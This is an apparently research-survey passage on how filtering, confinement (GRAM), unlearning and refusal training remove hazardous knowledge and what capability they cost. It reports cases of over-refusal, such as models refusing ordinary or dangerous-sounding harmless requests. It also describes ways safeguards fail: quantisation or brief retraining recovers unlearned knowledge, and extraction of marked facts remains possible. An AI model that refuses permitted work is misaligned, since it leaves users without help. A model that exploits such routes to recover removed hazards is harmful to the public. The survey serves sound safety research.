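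The evidence on harmless abilities is more useful. Chen and colleagues tested models on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, the whole of MMLU, mathematics, and predicting prose and code. At the chosen threshold, filtering did not significantly lower performance on any of these. At the other thresholds they tried, it did not seem to hurt performance on science, MMLU, prose or code. The mathematics results were noisier, with filtering lowering the score at some thresholds and raising it at others. Real harm would normally grow as the filter removed more text, so this pattern looks more like chance.

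An accurate classifier doesn't guarantee an effective filter. The most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model prompted to spot hazardous text. Running it on the whole corpus was too expensive, so they used a small model for the first pass and Claude for a second. The combined filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that the artificial documents used to test the classifiers were too unlike real pretraining text. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered text to find out how the filter affects hazardous knowledge or anything else.

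### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents wastes harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous. It also misses hazardous sentences in documents that are mostly about something else, and models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. The other version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

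Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable ideas. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. They trained a small classifier on these labels, using the text on both sides of each token, and ran it on the full corpus.

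The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, replacing medical tokens produced the 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

The figure of 7,000 is approximate. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Their largest model would therefore have used only about 870 times as much computation as their smallest. To estimate a 7,000-fold slowdown, they presumably had to extend the unfiltered curve beyond the models they trained. The exact multiple depends on that extension, but the slowdown was certainly very large, and much larger than with document filtering.

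Test results for the largest models are consistent with the loss measurements. Either kind of filtering lowered scores on two medical licensing and entrance exams to around chance. Models trained on token-filtered text wrote far worse answers to common health questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered MMLU scores in biology but had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or non-science subjects.

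Rathi and Radford compared filtering tokens with filtering documents by training models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. When both methods reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, filtering tokens reduced performance in biology less. Very aggressive filters of either kind made the models worse at everything.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested both methods independently on models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, each filter removed 20% of tokens. They measured the change in loss on general text that survived the filter and on the correct answers to exam questions.

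| Change in loss from filtering | Whole documents | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General text | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| General exam questions | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Biology questions | +0.44 | +1.01 |
| Medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 |

Document filtering hardly changed general ability. The filtered model improved slightly on general text, probably because it was trained on more general text in place of the removed medical text. Performance on biology fell much more than on other subjects, as its overlap in vocabulary with medicine would suggest.

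Token filtering harmed the model's performance in both medicine and biology more than twice as much as document filtering did. With both methods, the loss on biology questions rose about a third as much as the loss on medical ones, so token filtering was no more selective at this setting. This does not contradict Rathi and Radford's result, because a document filter aggressive enough to do the same damage to medicine might have harmed biology even more. But a developer who switches to token filtering and keeps removing the same amount of text should expect more harm to neighbouring subjects.

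### Does a model need bad text to behave well?

Some researchers object that a model has to know what harmful material looks like to avoid it. The evidence mainly concerns toxic text, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and hatred.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text filtered in various ways. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising toxicity. Most question-answering scores also fell, even on unrelated topics. A filter that removed 2% of the text had almost no effect on the average score, while one that removed 24% lowered it by 2.0%.

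Longpre and colleagues note that having less text may explain the drop in question answering. But when another of their filters removed 27% of the same corpus, choosing documents that looked low in quality, the average rose by 1.2%, which makes this explanation less likely. The toxicity filter probably removed unusually valuable text. In a second corpus they examined, books were among the best-written sources and also the most toxic, since novels contain plenty of swearing and violence.

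Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from zero to 25%. As expected, adding more posts generally made the models more toxic before any detoxification, but it also made them easier to detoxify.

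The researchers mainly reduced toxicity by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. On one test, scored from 0 to 100, weak steering lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 36.3 for the clean model and from 49.5 to 16.3 for the model trained with 10% toxic text. Preference training, in which the models learned from an AI system's ratings of different answers, had a similar effect, leaving toxicity at 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the other.

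Li and colleagues suggest that a model which rarely sees toxic text does not represent it clearly. The little it learns would overlap with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity would disturb those ideas too. Their measurements partly support this. A simple classifier detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 4chan posts than from that of one trained without them.

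The advantage is less clear when steering reduces both models' general ability by a similar amount. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss to 2.88, and medium steering raised the loss of the model trained on toxic text to 2.85. At these settings, the model trained on toxic text was much less toxic on one test (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other (14.3 against 13.3). It had also trained on more text overall, because the researchers added the 4chan posts without removing anything.

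Rathi and Radford found that removing a body of knowledge can make later safety training work better. They taught their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. A model trained on text with medical tokens replaced refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. But a model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

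Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is easy for medicine, which has a distinctive vocabulary. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words, so a model that has never seen them used abusively can't recognize it by its vocabulary. Rathi and Radford also confirmed a weakness that their explanation predicts. Models trained on filtered text struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach such a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

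O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction that fits both sets of results. Tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime require no precise information, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. They offer this as a hypothesis, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of filtering in otherwise identical models at large scale. For now, it is a sensible guide that gives developers good reason to filter out pathogen research and much less reason to filter out everything unpleasant.

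Developers can instead keep the hazardous text and label it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during further pretraining, to try to keep the model's scientific knowledge intact. This avoids the loss in neighbouring subjects, but the model still learns the hazardous facts. Chen and colleagues object to labelling methods in general because a user who gets around the model's training might be able to extract those facts.

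### From small models to frontier systems

All of these language models are small and weak by the standards of late 2026. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored about 45% on MMLU and had no training in following instructions or acting as agents. It is unclear whether filtering would have as little effect on the general capability of the most capable systems.

The available trends suggest that filtering may not do more harm to useful abilities as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the damage that document filtering did to performance on biology and general questions did not rise steadily as models grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford argue that large models need fewer examples, so they can learn the retained domains well from the text that survives an aggressive filter. But they warn that this same ability might let a sufficiently capable model learn a dangerous skill from the few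 examples that slip through, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The tests are a weaker part of the evidence, because multiple-choice exams mostly measure whether a model recalls facts and recognises good answers. People now use the best models for work that takes hours or days, such as writing software or planning research, and none of these experiments tested such work. A model with small gaps in basic biology might answer separate exam questions nearly as well as one without them, yet make a mistake in a long laboratory plan. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

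How much capability a model loses to filtering also depends on the subject removed. Medicine is much broader than the knowledge a developer would want to remove, so Rathi and Radford's experiments may exaggerate the loss from a narrow filter for weapons. Computer security is a harder case, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit skills closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive security. A filter that removed this knowledge could make a model worse at ordinary programming, and the biology experiments offer little guidance on how much worse.

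Filtering also removes less ability than a closed-book exam suggests. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. They lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and use the information in it.

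A model with a search tool can look up what the filter removed if the information is public, which makes filtering less effective for safety but also limits the loss of capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version connected to a database of the missing material. Those users would recover much of what filtering took away, though looking up facts may be a poor substitute for the broad familiarity that comes from training.

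### Filtering in released models

Several developers say they filter hazardous text out of the training data for models they release, but they publish too little for outsiders to measure any resulting loss of capability. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, made this complaint in a 2025 blog post of the same name. The post cites the documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and reports that OpenAI and other developers had not described their methods, how much text they removed, or how this affected capability. Without a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, outsiders cannot tell whether any weakness in the model's knowledge of biology comes from the filter.

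Some filters have little to do with weapons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed sexual content and personal information from its training data before pretraining. They planned to add filters for individual harms later.

Biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, provide better evidence. Their developers have left whole groups of viruses out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes two released models trained this way. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open's training data excludes a large set of viral proteins. The model's developers found that this made it much worse at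 predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only a little worse for other proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues then ran a controlled version. They trained models of an older design, ESM-2, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, on protein data with and without viral proteins. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 in either direction. Growing to 3 billion parameters made both sets of models better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

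The damage varied widely among virus families. In the largest model, filtering mostly harmed predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions of mutation effects in the influenza family hardly changed, so removing every known viral protein still left intact much of the model's skill with one of the most worrying families. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering did the most harm where the unfiltered models had performed best, and those models had been especially good at predictions for retroviruses.

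Further training on the excluded proteins restored the largest model's missing skill to the unfiltered level for $47 to $79 of computing. In models with 650 million parameters, this raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, so restoring the knowledge harmed other abilities more than excluding it had. Rathi and Radford suggest deliberately using this kind of later training for language models. A company could release the filtered model to the public, then add the dual-use material to a copy for trusted users, without paying to train a second model from scratch.

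## Confining or erasing knowledge inside a model

Filtering the training data leaves a model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, so a company that wants to offer that knowledge to trusted users needs a second model. Confinement and unlearning both let a model train on everything. Confinement sets aside certain parameters for a hazardous subject, which the developer can delete after training. Unlearning alters the shared parameters of a finished model. In experiments so far, small models trained with confinement have performed as if they had been trained with a few per cent less computation, but unlearning has often damaged knowledge that the researchers meant to keep.

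### Storing each hazardous subject separately

In ordinary training, every piece of text can adjust every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed letting each kind of text adjust only the parameters chosen for it. Shilov and colleagues used this idea to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. This was the experiment in which general learning slowed by 6%. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads (the components that pass information between words) in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could adjust only these reserved parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training.

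Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects in one model. They developed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds extra neurons to every layer, with a separate group, or module, for each hazardous subject.
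2. When the model reads general text, its general parameters learn as usual. Now and then a random module is switched on and learns too, so that the model performs well on general text whether or not the module is there.
3. When the model reads virology, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module to predict the next token. The module always learns from the result, while the general parameters stay frozen for much of this text.
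4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module or keeps it for trusted users.

With four modules, each on or off, one training run gives 16 configurations. Filtering would need 16 separate runs. Roland and colleagues' main tests covered five of the 16, with all modules off or just one on. They also tried all four together, and the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone.

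They measured performance with a compute ratio, roughly the inverse of the slowdown used in the filtering experiments. A ratio of 0.94 on a given type of text means the model predicts that text as well as an ordinary model did after 94% of its training.

### What GRAM cost in three tests

The first test used two million short children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. One story opens with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside before dawn. The model continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, but wrote about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted.

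| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the ratio after the researchers, acting as attackers, briefly retrained each model on the removed topics. GRAM and filtering had almost the same results throughout, and their difference on general stories is within the margin of error.

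Stricter confinement reduced general performance more. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general parameters as frozen whenever the model learns from hazardous text, but in this test Roland and colleagues froze them only 70% of the time. The ratio on general stories was 0.90 when they always froze them and 0.97 when they never did, but never freezing them also raised the ratio on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The general parameters evidently learn something useful from every topic, so a developer who keeps a topic out of them loses some of that benefit. The drop in general performance may also depend on how much text the developer confines. When the separate topics made up 20% of the training text, the ratio on general stories was about 0.88.

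Hazardous subjects make up much less of a real training set. The second test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four special subjects. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. The model's general performance stayed close to an ordinary model's trained with the same computation, and Anthropic reports that removing a module did not degrade general performance.

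For the third test, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. General performance stayed near the ordinary model's at every size. The gap on removed subjects widened as the models grew, which is encouraging, though they ran each of the two largest sizes only once. The gap is also relative, and they note in a blog post on the results that larger models were still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects.

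GRAM may remove hazardous knowledge better than filtering does when labels are poor. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from a 400-million-parameter GRAM model and let all its parameters learn from the unlabelled text. After they deleted every module, the model's ratio on the hazardous subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filtered model that had trained on the unlabelled hazardous text as if it were harmless. On general text, the GRAM model's ratio was slightly lower than the filtered model's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

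Shilov and colleagues propose that once some parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly adjusts those same parameters. In their test with English and Spanish stories, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as a model would normally learn from 965,000. A developer who can tolerate missed documents has less reason to use an aggressive filter that also catches immunology textbooks.

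A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM in the main tests. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, then taught it each hazardous subject through a small removable add-on (a LoRA adapter). This matched GRAM when one adapter was on, but performance fell on every kind of text when all four were on. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, confining many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

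All three GRAM tests measured only how well a model predicts the next token. Nobody has yet shown that a model with a deleted module can write software or plan research as well as an ordinary one. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation between modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### Why unlearning damages neighbouring subjects

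Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, but the developer has to change parameters that many subjects already share. A layer represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W. If unlearning changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔW × h. Suppose the developer designs ΔW to respond only to the direction that h takes for a hazardous passage. If h for a harmless passage has the same length but points 25 degrees away, the output for that passage changes about 91% as much (cos 25°), and the change would be zero only if the two directions were at right angles.

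Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives reasons to expect small angles. Vaccine design and pathogen enhancement share a vocabulary, from which a model's early layers build general concepts. Models also store more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features must share neurons.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They made 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, each set on one topic, and had models unlearn one set at a time. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on the erased passages, on other passages about the same topic and on unrelated topics. The harshest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the erased text less likely. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it multiplied perplexity by 5.20 on the erased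 passages, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on unrelated topics. The increase on unrelated topics means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell to about 41% of its previous value.

The model lost fewer facts than these figures might suggest. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the erased passages, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for unrelated topics. Still, the drop on unrelated topics was almost a third of the drop on the erased passages. Gradient ascent is also an extreme case, because Su and colleagues' version did nothing to protect other knowledge. Two gentler methods also did less damage to unrelated topics than to closely related ones, but they erased much less, raising perplexity on the erased passages by only 5% to 65%.

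Developers can predict some of the harm from unlearning before they do it. Su and colleagues trained statistical models to make this prediction, mainly from how similar the erased passages were to the tested ones. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best statistical model explained about 70% of the variation in harm on a topic it was not trained on.

### Separating harmful and harmless uses of the same concept

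Distance between topics helps little when the same concept has both harmful and harmless uses. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 such concepts, including encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. They trained models on both halves of each pair, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. An AI judge scored the models' answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1.

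| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained only on the harmless half | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text and is designed to keep it steady on harmless text. It gave the largest difference of the four methods, but only half that of a model never trained on the harmful answers. Gradient ascent made the model safe mainly by making it useless, even though this version also trained it to preserve the harmless answers.

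The bottom row suggests that much of the damage comes from the unlearning methods and that harmful and harmless uses can be separated. But that model had already had ordinary pretraining and probably knew a good deal about the harmful uses. Its scores show that a model can behave differently in the two cases, which is easier to achieve than giving it the harmless knowledge without the harmful knowledge.

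Ronchetti's method tries to prevent the damage by allowing only changes that don't affect how the model handles harmless text. It records h for harmless questions close to the hazardous subject, finds its main directions, and blocks any weight change that would act along them. In the layers it edits, an average of 8% of the directions accounted for 95% of the harmless activity, which left most directions open to changes.

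The method preserved harmless answers but often failed to remove the hazardous knowledge. One version kept accuracy on matched harmless questions at 99.6% or higher. In the small model Granite, it lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 38.4% to 31.5%, removing about half of the margin above chance. In Gemma, accuracy fell only from 41.1% to 39.1%, about an eighth of the margin above chance.

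Unlearning can also reduce a model's capability without removing the targeted knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, retraining on 13 million tokens of biology text restored a model's biology knowledge when the researchers had used RMU to remove it, compared with 92 million tokens when they had confined the knowledge and deleted it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per parameter, a common way of making it cheaper to run. The knowledge was still in the model, and rounding the parameters erased the small changes that had hidden it.

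### Marking hazardous sentences instead of erasing them

*Mark, Don't Erase* describes Token Inoculation, a method that marks hazardous sentences during further pretraining. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company never supplies the marker in normal use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The harmless subjects are biology, virology and non-science subjects from MMLU, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

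| Model | Hazardous biology | Harmless subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |

Token Inoculation kept 93% of the original score on harmless subjects, slightly more than RMU. The loss varied a lot between models: Llama 3.1 and the smallest Qwen model kept only about 78% of their scores, while Phi-4 lost nothing. Virology scores fell most because the subject is closest to the hazardous material. When the 14-billion-parameter model had to write its own answers, it got 29.5% of harmless virology questions right, down from 34.3%, and refused to answer 30.1% of the questions.

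Knowing the hazardous answers seems to help a model refuse more precisely. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). Because the knowledge remains in the model, the method suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers but offers little protection once someone else has the parameters.

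### When a dangerous skill is an ordinary skill

All of these methods depend on a developer being able to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. This is plausible for the recipe for a particular toxin, but less so for hacking, which may require little more than good programming skills.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is the most striking evidence for this view. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. The company's security testers, quoted in *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), called the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". A developer can therefore produce a model with strong hacking skills without trying to. But Mythos's pretraining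 data presumably included a great deal about computer security, so the case doesn't show whether those skills would emerge without any security text.

The evidence from biology and chemistry is mixed. Models tested with *FUSE* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous capabilities, scored up to 16.8 points lower on a subset of questions about enabling knowledge than on the full set, so general scientific ability does not automatically bring the more hazardous kind, though those questions may just be harder. *Mark, Don't Erase* compared a model's internal activity on hazardous biology questions and harmless virology questions. About 43% of the harmless questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. However, the comparison reduced 5,120 dimensions to two, and questions that overlap in those two may be far apart in the rest.

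Kale and Harris found that the easiest concepts to separate differed between models. Automation was among the three easiest for most methods in a small Qwen model but among the three hardest for every method in Llama. If harmful and harmless uses were inseparable by nature, the same concepts should be hard to separate in every model.

A matched pair of models would give a much clearer answer. A developer could train one on everything and the other on the same data without any text on computer security, then test both on attacking software, repairing it and writing ordinary programs. If the second model could still break into systems, the skill would come from general programming ability, and removing security text would achieve little. If it could not, and was also worse at repairs and ordinary programming, the knowledge needed for attacks would be entangled with the knowledge needed for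 other programming. If it was worse only at attacking, the skill would be separable. GRAM's cybersecurity module does not settle this, because it was trained on academic papers and the researchers tested only how well the model predicted other such papers.

One method's failure is weak evidence of entanglement, since a better method may succeed. The evidence would be stronger if filtering, confinement and unlearning all removed the same amount of harmless ability for each reduction in the dangerous skill, and if the loss persisted in larger models. A capable enough model might also infer the missing knowledge. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong argues that removal would still be useful, at least for models that companies run themselves, because a user would have to supply large amounts of virology in the prompt, which takes extra computation and gives the company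 a chance to notice.

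## Training a model to refuse harmful requests

Developers can also leave hazardous knowledge in a model and train the model not to share it. This takes far less computation than pretraining on filtered data. But refusal training changes weights that the model also uses for algebra, programming and other tasks. Simple versions of this training have cut the scores of some reasoning models roughly in half. The most careful versions have lowered scores by less than a point on average, although particular skills still get worse.

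### How learning to refuse can damage other skills

Developers usually teach refusal in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model harmful requests followed by refusals and adjust its weights to make those refusals more likely. In reinforcement learning, they have the model write several answers, score them with a program, and adjust its weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

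Both methods rely on a gradient, a calculation of how to change every weight to improve the answers fastest. It uses only the examples in the current batch. If those are all requests for help with crimes, the gradient contains no information about how the same weights help solve equations. A step that makes refusals more likely can therefore make correct algebra less likely, and nothing later in the training will correct the damage. Researchers call this forgetting, although the model may still have a skill it has stopped using.

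A common safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from the original model's. The penalty protects old skills, but it also makes refusal harder to train, because the original model answers harmful requests.

### Early remedies

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found an early case of forgetting when tuning GPT-3 lowered its scores on reading, translation and HellaSwag. To limit the declines, they combined each update towards preferred answers with an update towards predicting ordinary pretraining text. This reduced the declines on every test and raised HellaSwag above its original level, and human raters liked the answers just as much. Reading and translation scores still stayed somewhat below GPT-3's. Strengthening the penalty for drift worked less well, as it made the answers less popular and never fully restored the reading scores.

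In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked forgetting in a model with 3 billion parameters as they trained it. The model wrote several answers to each request, and they trained it on the answer that a scoring model rated highest. As the ratings rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

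They then compared ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and replaying old pretraining text. One of the simplest methods worked best: averaging the model's weights from before and after the training. If a weight was 0.30 before and 0.50 after, an equal average sets it to 0.40. The developer can try other ratios without training again. Averaging beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when the researchers replayed four times as much old text as there was new data. They suggest that replay did worse because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

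Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the ratings and the other skills. Lin and colleagues think this is because early layers handle basic features that every task needs, such as word meanings. They then chose a separate ratio for each third of the model. In Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of its answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the tax.

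Neither experiment shows how much of the forgetting came from learning to refuse, because neither trained on refusals alone.

### Large losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how refusal training affects them. Its main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from one of two collections. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before refusing.

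| Model | Competition maths (AIME24) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Maths (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on every test than it had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points on average and only halved the harmful answers. Its 10-point drop on AIME24 amounts to three problems, because that test has only 30.

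Reasoning training had also weakened the model's earlier safety training. It raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, although the worked maths solutions presumably contained no encouragement to answer harmful requests. The model then lost much of its mathematical ability during the safety training that followed. This pattern looks more like a general weakness of training on one thing at a time than a special conflict between safety and reasoning.

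All 1,000 DirectRefusal examples also train the model to stop reasoning after one sentence. A model that does this on a maths test will do badly even if it has lost no mathematical knowledge. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why SafeChain reduced performance much less.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the GPQA science test with two other reasoning models built from the same base. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198. They suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled the model's own writing. But the training may have had little effect overall, since the DeepSeek model's share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other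 model, LIMO, lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer adds safety training after reasoning training. They used only supervised fine-tuning on safety examples, so their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They note that the final training stage of DeepSeek's R1 model aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning at the same time.

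### Safety examples in the model's own words

If unfamiliar writing causes the damage, a developer can have the model rewrite the safety examples before training on them. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, rewrite each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words. They kept the original wording where the rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the task, then fine-tuned the model as usual.

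Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its scores after training on three collections of safety examples.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
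| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, more than half from R1-ACT and a fifth from STAR-1. It reduced safety only slightly or not at all. In a further test with 600 examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with none reworded to 66.4% with all reworded.

Refusal may require only a very small change to the model. Xie and colleagues found that training on ten examples raised the share of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the collection. The model could evidently already detect most harmful requests and needed only a little training to refuse them. However, its detection was crude, as the versions trained this way also refused about half or more of a set of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.

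The best result came from training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. With reworded examples, the model averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score, and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without becoming worse at reasoning. It is weaker evidence about why, because the same kind of add-on trained on the original wording left the safety score unchanged. That version seems to have learned almost nothing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of changing fewer weights.

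The size of the loss also depends heavily on how researchers train and test. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, as Huang and colleagues had done, and got nearly the same score on GPQA. But their model scored 74.4% on MATH500, compared with 48.8% for Huang and colleagues' model. A safety tax measured on one test in one paper could easily be far off.

### Protecting other skills during training

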